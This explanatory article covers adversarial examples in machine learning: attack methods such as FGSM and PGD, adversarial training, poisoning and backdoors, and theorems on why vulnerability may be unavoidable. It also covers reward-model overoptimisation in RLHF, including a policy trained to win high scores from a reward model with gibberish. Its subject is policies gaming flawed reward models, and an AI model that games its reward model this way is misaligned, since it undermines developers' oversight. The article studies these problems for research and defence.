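# Adversarial vulnerability and the safety of deep learning

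## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. In the standard illustration, a neural network (a program made of layers of simple connected units that learns a task from labelled examples) correctly labels a photograph "panda". Someone then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network gives the photograph a wrong label. Driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection use deep learning (neural networks with many layers), so errors that an outsider can cause at will are a practical concern in these applications.

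### The discovery and its forerunners

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, recount that the group was trying to see what a network had learned, not looking for a security hole, so it searched for the smallest change to a picture that would flip its label. The group expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but almost nothing visible did. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the group turned a series of correctly classified photographs into near-copies that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

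Random noise harms a classifier much less than changes chosen to fool it. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A network's accuracy on noisy inputs is therefore very weak evidence of its accuracy on adversarial ones.

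The same group also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example built to fool one model can also fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. Examples built against the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, not much more often than random noise did. When they enlarged the same changes by a little over half, the rate rose to 43%. Random noise of equal size fooled the second network only 2.7% of the time, so the two networks shared some weaknesses.

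Recent papers, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), typically credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli reasonably object to this dating. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers had learned to beat e-mail filters by inserting words typical of honest mail and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. They modelled this as a game in which every change carries a penalty for the spammer, who stops when the penalty exceeds the gain, because an unreadable message won't sell anything. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter completely.

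Those filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word. For some years people hoped that more complicated classifiers would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 paper by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, whose most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on 0.025% of the files. But that attack suited linear classifiers. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) showed how to attack nonlinear ones by following the slope of the classifier's own score. Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote it and later used its method to refute their earlier claim.

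The attacker in that paper's PDF experiment works under real constraints. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions. Five to ten added keywords were enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. An attacker who had never seen the detector's insides did nearly as well by training a substitute detector on 100 files. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the search had no slope to follow and stalled. It got moving again when Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled it towards typical legitimate files. An attack's failure rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is safe or the search got stuck.

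### The terms

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model has adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

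Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. To choose the direction of each adjustment, the training program computes a gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to find how to change each pixel so that the loss rises.

The alteration is called the perturbation, $\delta$. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the entries, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one entry. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated norm. A very common budget is 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and programs usually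 divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. Some papers omit the division and write $\varepsilon = 8$.

The perturbation budget is a rough stand-in for the condition that a person would still judge the input correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which makes the classifier's failure meaningless.

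There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the perturbation's size and did as much damage as possible within it. Biggio and Roli argue that only the second version tests security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the label changes. They recommend repeating the test with larger limits and plotting how accuracy falls.

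None of this means much without a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and may change. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Between these two cases, an attacker who knows roughly what kind of model is in use can train a substitute, attack it, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Biggio and Roli add that the term "black box" slightly understates what the attacker knows, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

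### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only addition and multiplication. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results into a score, $w^\top x$. A perturbation changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. If no entry may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the most effective choice is to move every entry by exactly $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

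$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

The score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. Reversing the sign of every input change lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose the classifier takes the 150,528 inputs of the colour image above, each with a weight of magnitude 0.001, and the budget is 8/255. Changing one input by the full budget lowers the score by at most about 0.00003, but changing all of them can lower it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If the score started at 2.35 and the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, the attack reduces the probability it gives the right class from 91% to about 9%.

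Random noise of the same size per input has much less effect, because most of the contributions cancel when each sign is random. The average change is zero and the standard deviation is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.012. A change of one standard deviation would move the 91% by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The deliberately chosen change is 388 times larger. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, 150,528, so it grows with input size. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, it would be only 28.

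Goodfellow and colleagues showed the same effect as in the toy case with a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits. When each pixel could be adversarially changed by up to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which leaves the digits easy to read, it misclassified 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the arithmetic carries over to deep networks, even though these are not linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this makes the networks "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". They explained transfer by arguing that models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same perturbation lines up with all of them. In one test, when a deep network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified a digit under attack,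 they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption that networks behave linearly near an image. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, and it is possible to compute exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. If the assumption held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they did not, and that a line in the attack direction crossed more creases than a line in a random direction. It concludes that the assumption is false. That seems right for the strict version, but the number of creases does not show how sharply the slope changes at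 each one, and a function that bends gently can still be linear enough for the attack to work. Many tiny coordinated changes are still enough to fool a linear model, but whether that is the main reason deep networks fail is a separate question.

### The standard attacks and the standard defence

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their explanation, applies the linear trick to any network. It replaces the weights of the linear model with the gradient of the loss:

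$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This method uses a single gradient computation to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. On MNIST, again with a budget of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

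One big step is crude, because the gradient at the starting picture becomes a worse guide the further one moves. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues found that error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stayed between 63 and 69% even as the FGSM budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 pixel steps.

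Projected gradient descent (PGD) repairs this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step carries it outside. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. They ran the search from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concluded that no attack relying on gradients is likely to do much better. This is a conjecture supported by decent evidence. Certified robustness is a stronger guarantee, which requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction.

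The same authors wrote the defence, adversarial training, as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For given weights, the inner maximum finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum then chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with PGD, trains on the results, and attacks the next batch using the updated model. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on colour images, this takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

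Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on attacked inputs using a slow attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues had done so using FGSM, which cut their network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but not PGD. They also found that robustness requires larger networks. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every input the same label.

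To compare such models researchers use robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both qualifiers matter. Here is a single adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
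| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

These figures are old, but they show how a weak test can overstate robustness. Someone who tested this network only with adversarial examples made for an ordinary one would report 86% accuracy and think the problem nearly solved, but its robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. That figure is an upper bound because further testing can only lower it, by finding a better attack.

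### Other attacks on learning systems

Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, in which the attacker alters the model's input at the time of use but not the model itself. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Some poisoning makes the model worse for all users. A subtler kind plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally until an input carries a particular mark. Biggio and Roli reproduce the example of a tampered network that reads a stop sign as a speed limit. In privacy attacks, the attacker seeks information and doesn't need to cause a misclassification. By sending well-chosen queries, an attacker may copy the model, reconstruct a user's face or fingerprint template, or work out whether a given person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

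Researchers disagree about the cause of evasion. Some, including Goodfellow and colleagues, regard adversarial examples as a flaw in current models and training methods that should be repaired. Others regard them as a consequence of what models learn. In their view, the data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and training for accuracy encourages models to use them.

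## The argument from adversarial examples to safety

The dispute over what causes adversarial examples matters outside the field because some researchers rest a claim about safety on it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called them "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. The reasoning behind such claims goes roughly like this:

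1. Accuracy on a test set measures how well a model does on average, on data like its training data.
2. Adversarial examples show that a model with high accuracy can still make errors very close to inputs that it gets right.
3. Safe use requires a limit on how badly a model can fail as well as on how often it fails.
4. So someone who can't explain these errors can't say where the model will fail, and shouldn't call it safe.

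Test accuracy is, almost by definition, an average. Developers set aside some of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside. A score of 99% means that the model will get about one in a hundred further inputs from the same source wrong. Developers can't tell from the score which inputs those will be, or how the model will perform on inputs from other sources.

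The evidence for nearby errors is just as solid. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence, and a near-identical copy that the same classifier labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Adversarial training makes such errors rarer but doesn't remove them.

How much the worst case matters depends on what the system is used for. A photo album that mislabels a cat harms nobody, but one failure of a car's braking system can kill someone. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reproduce a comparison in which a defended image classifier makes up for its lower accuracy on ordinary images only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If a few errors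 do far more harm than the rest, the threshold could be much lower.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because explaining the errors isn't the only way to limit them. A certificate of robustness bounds a model's errors without explaining them. Engineers can also design the surrounding system to stay safe when the model makes mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a driverless car has to cope with stop signs that have blown over in the wind, so its designers can't make safety depend on the sign classifier. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that high test accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe, and that its developers also need an explanation, a proof or some form of containment.

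### With and without an attacker

The security version of the argument is that someone will exploit the errors. It holds only if an attacker gains from a wrong label, can get altered inputs to the model, and has no easier way to reach the same goal.

The diagnostic version of the argument does not depend on an attacker, because it treats the errors as a symptom of what the model has learned. If tiny changes in colour make a model label a picture of a cat as guacamole, the model has not learned what its developers intended about cats, and it may also fail in other cases where they expect it to work. Carlini, who works in computer security, says the guacamole example "is not a real threat", but he thinks it points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models.

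Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays has learned to use a faint texture left by one hospital's scanner. It will score well on held-out images from that hospital. But an attacker could change its diagnosis by altering the texture, and the hospital could accidentally do the same by switching to a new scanner.

Not every adversarial error has an everyday counterpart like this. Carlini argues that an adversary gives a good estimate of the true worst case, because if someone trying hard can't make a model fail, it won't fail by chance either. This is right if the attacker was free to try every input that might arise by chance. But an attacker's success doesn't mean that the same input will ever arise by chance, and the weak effect of random noise suggests that inputs with tiny adversarial perturbations rarely will. The diagnostic version of the argument therefore has to show that whatever causes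 adversarial errors also causes ordinary ones.

### When one model trains against another

Some training methods search for a model's errors even though nobody intends an attack. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many chatbot developers use, people say which of two answers they prefer, and the developers train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Where the reward model overrates a bad answer, this adjustment pushes the chatbot towards giving that answer, much as PGD moves a picture towards higher loss.

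FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) turned this into a general argument. FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, observed that most plans for aligning a powerful system (getting it to do what people intend) use helper models to train or check the main one. If the helpers have exploitable errors, the plans can fail. FAR AI rated the risk as high where the main system trains on the helper's score, because training then rewards the system for exploiting the helper's errors. It rated the risk lower for tools that only inspect a finished model. Some risk remains there because a laboratory whose expensive model fails a check will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the model several chances to pass because of an error in the tool. FAR AI described these ratings as subjective.

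Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured the effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, optimised answers against a proxy, and checked what the gold model thought of the results. In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell, following

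$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's normal output. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If quality peaked when the proxy chose among 19 answers, the formula implies that the gain would be gone by about 8,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $\beta \log d$ in place of $\beta d$.

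Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers that drift away from the reward model's training data, where its score stops tracking quality. Random error in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus some well-behaved independent noise, strong selection would partly favor answers with lucky noise, but true quality would still rise, though by less than the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues call the fall a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gilmer and colleagues had described adversarial robustness as an instance of the same law.

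The analogy is limited because Gao and colleagues' policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. They warn that their curves may break down for policies that can. They measured blind search running into errors, which can happen even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

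Later researchers deliberately searched for the errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to find answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low, assuming that such answers are probably bad. This method can only find errors that the two models don't share. Adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers, which is a reason to expect reward models to share some errors too.

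Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, show how far an unconstrained search can raise a reward model's scores. They trained a language model to score highly with the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, while a fixed scrambling step turned its output into unreadable text. In their more successful setting, the gibberish scored 43.8 on average, against 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5, and all 800 samples beat the reference for their prompt. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never beat the reference. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and deliberate attacks. The attacking model received only the scores, which is also what a policy receives in RLHF.

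Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, though, and the scrambling put the search outside ordinary language from the beginning. A chatbot in normal training starts from fluent text and is penalized for leaving it, so it is much less likely to end up outside ordinary language. The experiment shows that a model can rank high on a benchmark and still make enormous errors, but it is weaker evidence of how often training runs into them.

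Gibberish also isn't a small change to a good answer, so these outputs aren't adversarial examples in the narrow sense. That distinction does little to protect the reward model, because a policy doesn't have to stay close to any particular answer. Its only limit is the divergence that its developers allow.

How large should that budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie it to the amount of preference data. In their model every possible answer has a quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit $K$, the average gain over the starting policy can be at most about

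$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

This omits a constant that depends on how many of the answers suit a given prompt. The bound holds for any method of using the comparisons. Raising $K$ much beyond $\log M$ adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. Squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4.

The independence assumption is strong, because it means that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar answers. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

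### Objections and replies

Gilmer and colleagues accept that the errors are real but doubt that most research on them has much to do with security. Well over fifty papers on defences used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Pirates who restream a paid boxing match crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

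They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the network misclassifies one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network gets about one in eight unaltered photographs wrong, so the attacker would not need many attempts. Any defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier.

This is a good objection to the security version as researchers usually framed it in 2018, but it doesn't show that models are safe in the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits then available by drawing lines at random angles across the digits, which stayed readable. They typically needed six tries to cause an error. When they altered only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, accuracy fell to zero. Realistic attackers have more freedom than the small-perturbation rules allow,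 so a realistic threat model can make a classifier look worse.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, included a partial dissent in it. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. FGSM produces only one point for each picture, a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but that point is very likely to be an error for most undefended models. Unlike the test set attack, which depends on luck, FGSM works on whatever picture the attacker has.

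Catherine Olsson's *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) makes a distinction that Olsson says machine-learning experts usually know and people in the media and policy often miss. Stopping a classifier from confusing a cat with guacamole is an unsolved research problem. Whether anyone will be hurt by that confusion depends on facts about attackers and products, so a mislabelled panda doesn't by itself show that a car is dangerous.

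An unsolved problem can still matter for safety if a safety plan depends on solving it, and RLHF comes close to depending on a solution to adversarial examples. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving this one, since he counts over nine thousand papers on it in ten years, with very limited progress. FAR AI similarly favours alignment methods that would still work if their helper systems were vulnerable, although it says this approach needs more work.

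A more hopeful objection is that vulnerability is a symptom of incompetence and will fade as models improve. In its favor, FAR AI notes that pre-training on more data tends to make image classifiers more robust, and a model that understood pictures as well as a person does might be no easier to fool than a person. FAR AI's counterexample is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. A later adversary won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. One member of the team learned the strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, often beat another strong Go program by hand.

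Go is a narrow domain, but it should have favoured robustness, since the whole purpose of a Go program is to beat opponents. The result shows that superhuman skill on average doesn't guarantee robustness, though broader competence might. In March 2023 FAR AI gave subjective guesses of a 20% chance that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone solves it after that, and a 35% chance that no one ever does.

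### Evidence that would support or weaken each step

The claim that test accuracy misses something important would be weaker if accuracy reliably predicted robustness. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does for reward models. Those with equal error on held-out data were about equally robust to optimisation, whatever their combination of size and training data. The top-ranked reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's output is evidence against such a link. A useful test would compare many models of equal accuracy and measure how much their robustness varies.

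A model that keeps its ordinary accuracy and also withstands adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, would be the decisive evidence against the argument about errors close to ordinary inputs. The diagnostic version of the argument also needs evidence about what causes adversarial examples. If most of them exploit quirks of one trained model, they are weak evidence of how it will perform in a new hospital or on a new road. But the model's failures under attack and in new conditions may well have the same source if adversarial examples exploit patterns it relies on for its correct answers.

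Whether safe use requires a limit on worst-case behavior depends partly on what happens outside the laboratory. Incidents in which attackers chose adversarial inputs over simpler methods would support the security version of the argument, while a long record without such incidents would weaken it. For reward models, the argument would gain support if policies learned to exploit them during ordinary training, with the usual penalties applied, and then caused harm after release.

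The demand for an explanation is the easiest one to test. A good explanation of adversarial errors should predict which inputs a new model will get wrong before anyone attacks it. If no explanation makes such predictions, but proofs or outside controls still keep failures within bounds, then developers can make systems safe without understanding the errors.

FAR AI proposed testing the hope that capability will bring robustness by measuring how fast each improves as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen, and the case for treating adversarial examples as a safety problem will get stronger with every generation of models. If robustness improves faster, the gap could eventually close.

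## What mathematical theory proves about vulnerability

Robustness can catch up with capability only if robust classifiers exist and training can find them. Some theorems show how the data can make vulnerability unavoidable for every possible classifier. Others show how networks and their training tend to produce vulnerability even where a robust classifier exists. A better training method could repair only the vulnerability that training causes.

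Each theorem depends on some assumption about the data or the network, and several of these assumptions are false for photographs. Below, $d$ is the number of values in an input (its dimension), and $n$ is the number of training examples.

### Small error sets in high dimensions

On a globe of radius 1, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface has its edge 0.98 above the plane of the equator, so a random point on the globe is usually far from the cap. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, the edge of a 1% cap is only 0.006 above the equator. The squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so in $d$ dimensions each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Almost all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

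Suppose the cap is the set of points that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier is right 99% of the time, but nearly all the points it gets right are close to the equator and so close to an error. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point of all error sets that cover the same share of the sphere. The bound therefore holds for every classifier, whatever its design.

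Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset on which this reasoning is exact. (Justin Gilmer also led the critique of small-perturbation research described earlier.) One class consists of points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the other of points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

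$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction $\mu$ of a bell curve begins. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. This bound grows very slowly as accuracy improves. A model with one error in ten million would still have errors within about 0.23 of a typical point.

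The experiments largely matched the formula. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. They then ran PGD, keeping the search on the sphere, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever the error rates were high enough to measure, the errors were about as far away as the theory allows. On this dataset, a network can push its errors further away only by making fewer of them.

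Handwritten digits don't lie evenly on a sphere. MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, so a classifier's errors can all lie far out along one of the directions with large variation. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. No real model makes these errors, but because such a set is possible, no theorem that ignores how the model works could prove that a model with 1% error must have errors closer than that on average. An ordinary convolutional network (a network that slides the same small sets of weights across the whole picture) had an error rate of 0.7% and errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow a classifier about five times as robust with similar accuracy, so something else must explain most of that network's vulnerability.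 The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### From spheres to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for the cube, which suits images better because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With at least the following probability, the classifier either gets the image wrong already or has an error within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

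$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

$U$ measures how tightly the class is bunched up. It is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, relative to the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube. The lowest possible value, $U = 1$, describes a class of images that look like television static, with every pixel independent of its neighbours. For such a class, the probability is above 99.9% at $\varepsilon = 1$. That distance is tiny in 150,528 dimensions, where opposite corners of the cube are 388 apart.

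But $U$ grows enormously as soon as the images have some structure. Suppose each class keeps every pixel value in one half of its range, dark in some places and light in others, with a different pattern for each class. Each value then doubles $U$, so $U$ reaches $2^{150{,}528}$. The formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ is about 129, which is more than enough to turn a typical image of the class uniformly grey.

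Neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly resemble each other, so $U$ must be very large for real images, but nobody knows how large. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. Their bound is also weak for the $\ell_\infty$ budgets that most researchers use, unless the class occupies a very small part of the cube.

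Shafahi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that structure matters more than size. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, and compared them with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues think this is because photographs are less bunched up than digits, which lowers the fundamental limit on their robustness. This fits the theorem, but photographs are also harder to classify even without an attack, and a comparison of two datasets can't separate these explanations.

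The theorem assumes that every point in the cube gets a class label, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that answers "don't know" for most of the cube. But an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. This would be a nuisance in a photo album and possibly dangerous in a car.

### Errors in random noise

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, proved a theorem that applies to real images by adding noise whose distribution they chose themselves. They made many copies of a single picture and added to each pixel value in each copy a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

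The simplest case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary, meaning that a flat surface separates the inputs it labels correctly from those it gets wrong. Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$ and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, however many dimensions there are. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations out, so the boundary must be about 0.23 away from the clean picture. In general, the distance $r$ to the nearest error is

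$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

The whole noise vector is much longer, because it also has a component in every other direction. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 38.8 for 150,528 dimensions. So a classifier that is right after 99% of random changes of length 38.8 still has an error only 0.23 away, about 167 times closer. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has length 5.54 and the ratio is 24. In three dimensions the effect disappears, because typical noise has length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

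These numbers explain the old observation that random noise rarely causes a classifier to make mistakes, while tiny, deliberately chosen changes do. A classifier can be expected to have a low error rate in heavy noise even when there is an error close by. Removing the nearby error is hard, because doubling the distance of 0.23 would require the error rate at the same noise level to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

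For a given error rate, a flat decision boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the noisy copies, so real boundaries, which aren't flat, can do no better. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if any classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. The result applies to photographs because it requires only that the noise be Gaussian, which it is by construction, and that it leave the correct label unchanged.

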